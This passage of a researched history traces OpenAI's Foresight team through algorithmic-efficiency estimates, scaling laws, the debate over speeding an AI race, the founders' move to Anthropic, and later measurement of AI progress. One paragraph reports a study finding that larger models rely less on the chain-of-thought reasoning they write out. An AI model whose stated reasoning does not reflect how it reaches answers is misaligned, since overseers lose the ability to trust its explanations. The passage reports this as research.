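Koehler questioned how Hernandez could call the two effects similar in size when algorithms had contributed a factor of 25 and compute a factor of 300,000. Hernandez replied that the factors multiply, so doubling either has the same effect. On that basis, algorithms supplied 4.6 of the 23 doublings in effective compute. Moore's law would have supplied three over six years, and most of the rest came from spending more and using more chips in parallel. Hernandez had thought of compute as the main driver of progress, with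 algorithms more or less ready in the background, but after this result he thought any model of progress that included only one of them was "kind of doomed".

He also considered 25 a minimum, mainly because the measurement starts with AlexNet and so leaves out the advance that AlexNet itself represented. The first system to do something may use 100 or 1,000 times less compute than older methods would have needed. For example, Hernandez and Brown guessed that DQN, an early Atari-playing program, might have needed at least 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to reach AlphaGo's level at Go. Nobody is likely to pay for that experiment, so gains of this kind don't appear in the data.

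His other reasons were more modest. Translation had improved faster than image recognition. Researchers had also tuned the later networks for their final accuracy, and nobody had tried to reach AlexNet's accuracy with as little compute as possible, so a deliberate attempt would probably have found a larger gain.

The argument about new capabilities is convincing, but the size of the missing gain is a guess. The lower bound is also less certain for AI as a whole than for image recognition, because Hernandez and Brown chose tasks on which progress was already obvious. The multiplication also assumes that algorithms help equally at every scale. The 25-fold gain comes from training runs of a few teraflop/s-days or less, while AlphaGo Zero used more than ten million times as much training compute as ShuffleNet v2. Hernandez and Brown repeated their test at ResNet-50's higher accuracy of 92.9 percent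 and found a similar halving time of 17 months. But training ResNet-50 took only five or six times as much compute as training AlexNet, so the second test covers little of that difference in scale.

### The public tracker

OpenAI promised to keep measuring algorithmic efficiency. It set up a public list of records, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), and invited researchers to add to it ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art"). The list began with two levels of performance in image recognition and two in translation. Hernandez and Brown hoped it would bring attention to good work done with little compute, often at universities. VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins publicly tracking AI model efficiency* (2020) noted that academic researchers had called in 2019 for papers to report efficiency alongside accuracy.

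OpenAI updated the tracker on 1 June 2020, within weeks of announcing it, but had not changed it again by January 2025. It contains only the results from the original study, and the folder for supporting calculations has just a placeholder file. The entry for ResNet-50's accuracy lists a tenfold reduction, but its figures fall from 17 to 0.75 teraflop/s-days, which is a 23-fold reduction. The only contact address was Hernandez's own at OpenAI, so the project probably depended on him.

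### Later estimates of algorithmic progress

If the compute needed halves every 16 months, efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year. Other researchers have since estimated higher rates, mostly for language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports a gain of roughly 20,000-fold in nine years, or about threefold a year, based on data from 230 models. It attributes about a fifth of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year.

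In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. They combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability and used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to algorithms. Their plausible range runs from no gain to 50-fold a year, largely because the estimates from the three families differed so much. The two older families yielded estimates of four or five times a year, and Llama 3.1 yielded twentyfold.

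These figures don't show that progress has sped up since 2019, because Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to reach one older level of accuracy in image classification, while Ho and colleagues measured general capability in much larger language models. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses the older figure, a doubling every 16 months, as its historical rate.

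Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, because they had too little data to check. Gundlach and colleagues tested this and found that the most important gain varies with scale. They removed modern improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much compute each had saved. Most reduced compute by less than half. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. This supports Hernandez and Brown's warning that such gains may combine unpredictably.

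The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it to about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. They estimated that the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the move to Chinchilla scaling together account for 88 percent of the gains they could explain by 2023, again on a logarithmic scale. For small training runs, they put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at less than 100-fold, a doubling time of at least 20 months, which is slower than Hernandez and Brown's rate for images. However, their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so their results for large models rely on a long extrapolation.

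If they are right, some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from growing compute. If nobody had improved on the transformer after 2017, its advantage over an LSTM would still have increased every year as labs trained larger models. Researchers would have measured rapid progress against an LSTM baseline but none against the first transformer. Effective compute would have no single value, because the multiplier would depend on the size of the training run and on the older model chosen for comparison. Progress measured this way would also slow if labs stopped increasing their compute, even if researchers kept finding new ideas at the same rate.

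## The safety dispute, the departures for Anthropic and what followed

Scaling laws let a lab estimate how good a larger model will be before paying to train it, and a safety team's work on them helped make the case for building GPT-3. OpenAI researchers described GPT-3 in a paper on 28 May 2020, four months after Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. It was the largest language model at the time, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the scaling study. Brown was the paper's lead author, and Amodei, Clark, Henighan, Kaplan, McCandlish and Sastry were among his 30 co-authors. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 essay, that members of its founding team had developed the scaling laws and that those results were part of their reason for training GPT-3.

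### Did better prediction make AI safer?

Hernandez had told Koehler and colleagues that better prediction made a lab both safer and more capable, and that the lab's effort on safety was what mattered. This reasonably describes one lab's priorities but leaves out what rival labs do with a published result. Hernandez came closer to that problem when discussing computer chips. Koehler worried that a safety-minded person who succeeded in the chip industry would speed up AI and leave less time to make it safe. Hernandez replied that a similar argument would count against most AI research. He said a world able to coordinate on slowing down sounded "amazing", but it seemed so far off that he generally didn't consider it. By September 2026 the idea had reached OpenAI's leadership, and its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called in *An Alien Mind* for international coordination as well as stronger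 safeguards.

Amodei and a former colleague have given another reason for counting the research as safety work. In a later conversation quoted in *Leon Lang's Shortform*, the colleague says the scaling research was done "as part of the safety team that Dario started at OpenAI", in order to forecast trends in AI, and Amodei agrees. People who went on to build a company around large models have an interest in remembering it this way, but Koehler was already calling Foresight a safety team in May 2020, before Anthropic existed.

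Critics argue that the research sped up a race. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who admired OpenAI's bet on scale, supplied much of the reasoning for this argument in a 2020 essay. He thought Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to match GPT-3 and lacked only the conviction that scaling would work. He quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who said the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that one could be built. If Gwern was right, publishing smooth curves and a working model gave rivals the conviction they lacked. He also asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, and added the answer "Roughly, yes" to the essay in October 2025.

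Some evidence weakens the charge against Foresight in particular. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published an early scaling study in 2017, so the basic pattern was already public. Pachocki dates OpenAI's own belief in scaling up compute to around the same year, before the team's first known work. Rivals were also slow to react. Gwern noted that 152 days after GPT-3 appeared, nobody had trained a comparable model. The team probably gave OpenAI's leaders numbers for something they already believed, and GPT-3 itself did more than the scaling curves to persuade everyone else.

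Several former members later conceded part of the critics' argument. Deep Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, including Amodei, Brown, Clark, Henighan, Kaplan and McCandlish, wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that scaling laws make large models a less risky investment and so encourage more developers to build them. They also pointed out that a model's overall error is predictable but its particular skills are not. GPT-3's smaller versions, for example, could hardly add three-digit numbers, but the full model got most such sums right.

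That second point is a problem for Hernandez's answer. A forecast of the loss shows investors what they mainly need to know, that a bigger model will be better, but it is little help to people working on safety, who need to know what the model will be able to do. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted which abilities GPT-3 would have.

The team's measurements helped outsiders think about the future, though the forecasts varied widely. Gwern guessed that GPT-3 made about twice as many errors as a person in predicting text, and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times as much compute, or about $10 trillion at 2020 prices. If compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, somebody would reach that level around 2027. If spending stayed near $1 billion and costs halved every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown had measured, the date would be about 2038. He called the extrapolation irresponsible,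 and said the 2027 date was a good reason to expect the compute trend to break.

### Karen Hao's report on the team

In February 2020, Hao reported that OpenAI had kept some of the team's results secret. She had spent three days at the lab's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people. She wrote that the Foresight team ran experiments to see how much existing algorithms would improve with more data and computing power, and that the results strengthened the leadership's belief in a strategy based on compute.

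OpenAI withheld these results for about six months because it saw them as its main competitive advantage. It told employees and interns not to reveal them, and those who left signed non-disclosure agreements. In January 2020 the team posted a paper without the lab's usual publicity. Other researchers had published similar results a few months earlier.

Hao does not give the paper's title, but the date and subject fit *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Her article shows that the team was using the name Foresight by February 2020, three months before Hernandez's interview.

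OpenAI had warned in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less over time. A delay for safety would have been consistent with that, but Hao's sources described a commercial motive. The secrecy also conflicted with the team's purpose, which Hernandez said was to give policymakers and the public better evidence. The delay was short, and OpenAI had published the team's earlier measurements, but it held back the finding that mattered most to competitors.

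Reaction to the article focused on the lab as a whole. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) highlighted Hao's report that employees' pay depended partly on how well they followed the charter. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praised OpenAI's research but urged it to share knowledge and avoid exaggeration. Elon Musk, however, singled out Amodei, tweeting that his confidence in him "for safety is not high", according to Inverse. Musk gave no reasons and said in the same tweet that he had very limited insight into the lab.

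### The departures for Anthropic

OpenAI announced on 29 December 2020 that Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. It said he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Altman wished them well and expected to keep working with them. OpenAI did not name the colleagues or mention a disagreement about safety.

Brown, Clark, Kaplan and McCandlish co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had also worked at OpenAI. Kaplan's departure from OpenAI differed somewhat from the others' because he kept his post at Johns Hopkins for a time. Henighan's career profile lists him at OpenAI until January 2021. It is less clear when Hernandez left, but he had moved to Anthropic by December 2021, when he co-authored one of its papers.

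Sastry was still at OpenAI in February 2024, when he was a lead author of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which argues that governments can use compute to oversee AI because chips are easy to count and few companies make them. Brockman and Sutskever, who had worked with him on the 2019 addendum, also stayed, although Sutskever left in 2024.

Anthropic introduced itself publicly in May 2021, when it announced $124 million in funding. It said it would research how to make large AI systems more reliable, easier to interpret and easier to steer. It did not criticize OpenAI. Its early list of past research by its staff included the scaling laws and *AI and Compute*.

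Amodei explained the departures more fully in later interviews. At a Fortune conference in 2023, he said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group within OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving with more compute, but that they needed work on safety as well as scale. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the group had not left over the Microsoft investment or because it opposed selling AI. He had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to do these things, and that he thought it more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to argue with someone else's.

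Amodei's notes from the time suggest a more serious conflict. According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation used more than 200 pages of them, along with memos by Sutskever, to argue that Altman had repeatedly neglected safety commitments he supported in public. The notes are good evidence of what Amodei thought, but he was a party to the dispute, and they can't establish why Henighan or Hernandez left.

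The first belief Amodei described in 2023 was essentially Foresight's main result. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted it and then trained much larger models. The people who left agreed with those who stayed about whether to scale at all.

### How the team ended

OpenAI never publicly announced that it was closing Foresight. Hernandez was still recruiting research engineers in May 2020. That October, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues extended the scaling laws to images, video and mathematics, so the research was still active two months before Amodei left. By the end of 2021, everyone who was plausibly on the team was at Anthropic. Foresight therefore probably ended during the winter of 2020 to 2021, but this is an inference from where its members went. OpenAI may have kept the name for a while or moved the remaining work to another group.

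The other safety teams Hernandez had described also lost their best-known researchers. Chris Olah, who led Clarity, co-founded Anthropic. Paul Christiano of Reflection left in January 2021 and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

OpenAI kept using small training runs to predict the performance of larger models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it described predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety.

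### What the members did next

In February 2021, Hernandez, Kaplan, Henighan and McCandlish published *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, based on work at OpenAI. Hernandez described Foresight as two theoretical physicists, one experimental physicist and himself. These four fit that description exactly, which makes it more likely that Kaplan belonged to the team.

They asked how much a model gains on a new task from what it has already learned elsewhere. They trained some models only on code in the programming language Python, and trained others on ordinary text first. Then they worked out how much extra Python a model starting from nothing would have needed to do as well as one that had read text. They called this the effective data transferred:

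effective data = 1.9 × 10^4 × (characters of Python)^0.18 × (parameters)^0.38

For a model with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python, pretraining has the same effect as training on about 250 million more characters of code. Making the model ten times larger multiplies that amount by 2.4, while collecting ten times as much Python multiplies it by only 1.5. The formula holds only when the new data is scarce, and its exponents come from one kind of task. Like effective compute, it expresses an improvement as the amount of a familiar resource that would have had the same effect.

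At Anthropic, Hernandez led a 2022 study, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. Web text contains many duplicates, and the study measured how much they harm a language model. He and his colleagues repeated 0.1 percent of the data 100 times, so that the copies made up a tenth of the training text and the rest was not repeated. A model with 800 million parameters then performed about as well as one half its size. The damage was worst at a middle level of repetition, probably because the model could just manage to memorize the copies and used much of its capacity doing so.

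They then looked inside the models and found that repetition particularly damaged induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and continue it. In 2020 Hernandez had felt that Clarity was the team closest to his own, and in this work he combined the two teams' approaches, with Olah as one of his co-authors.

His work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, overlapped with these studies. The December 2021 paper that places him at Anthropic was about training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. He was also one of about 30 people who co-wrote *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), led by Tamera Lanham. The paper tested whether the reasoning a model writes out determines its answer, for example by inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changed. On most tasks, the larger and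 more capable models relied less on their written reasoning. His individual contribution to either paper is unknown.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules about which safeguards its models need, is the clearest example of the team's measurements being used for safety. The first version, from September 2023, required new tests for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute rose fourfold during training. McCandlish was the first executive responsible for carrying out the policy, and Kaplan took over from him in 2024. The fourfold interval is arbitrary, and Anthropic wrote the rule for itself, but the rule shows how a lab could use effective compute, which Hernandez and Brown had called speculative, to decide when to stop and check its models.

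### Who measures AI progress now

In 2020 Hernandez could measure what went into AI much better than what came out. When he spoke to Koehler and colleagues, he suggested several ways to measure the output. One was to add up the money companies made from AI. He had heard that a new language model was helping with around 15 percent of Google searches, and he guessed that the value created was growing exponentially. A second was to track how many examples a system needs to learn something, since programs often played thousands of human lifetimes' worth of a game to master it. A third was to show researchers pairs of results from different years and ask which was more impressive. He thought this would probably show a constant rate of progress.

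METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, grew out of a project at Christiano's research center. It has since developed a measure that is easier to interpret than a loss curve because it is based on how long tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks, then found the task length at which each AI model succeeded half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though the tasks were tidier than most real work.

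Epoch AI, which Sevilla and others founded in 2022, now does most of the measuring of inputs that Foresight once did. It has far more data than Amodei and Hernandez had, but they could check most of their 2018 estimates with the people who built the systems. Leading labs now seldom publish how much compute went into their models, so outsiders have to infer it.

Kaplan has said the resulting estimates are often wrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, he wrote that public figures for the training compute of Claude, the company's AI model, have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Hernandez had come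 to a similar view in 2020, when the efficiency study persuaded him to stop thinking of compute as the main driver. Anyone could rerun that study from public code, but Kaplan's finding depends on figures that only Anthropic has in full.

OpenAI has begun to measure how much AI speeds up its own research. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the lab started counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because AI agents now handled many of those problems. A few people ran many agents, while most used them sparingly. OpenAI stressed that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. The number of experiments is an input to research, like the number of chips, so it could rise without the lab learning any faster.

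Hernandez had hoped that governments would take over some of this measurement, and they have done so in part. Britain set up an institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and the United States put a similar center inside NIST, the agency OpenAI had written to in 2019. These bodies mostly examine what particular models can do. Officials still depend heavily on Epoch AI and on what companies choose to disclose for long-run trends in compute and efficiency.

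The European Union has come closest to building the team's first measurement into law. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or about 116,000 petaflop/s-days, counts as a possible systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. Such a threshold is easy to apply but becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If efficiency rises threefold a year, developers can match a model that needed 10^25 operations with about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, well below the threshold. Regulators can lower the threshold or add tests of what models can do, but they need an estimate of algorithmic progress to know how quickly the threshold is going out of date.
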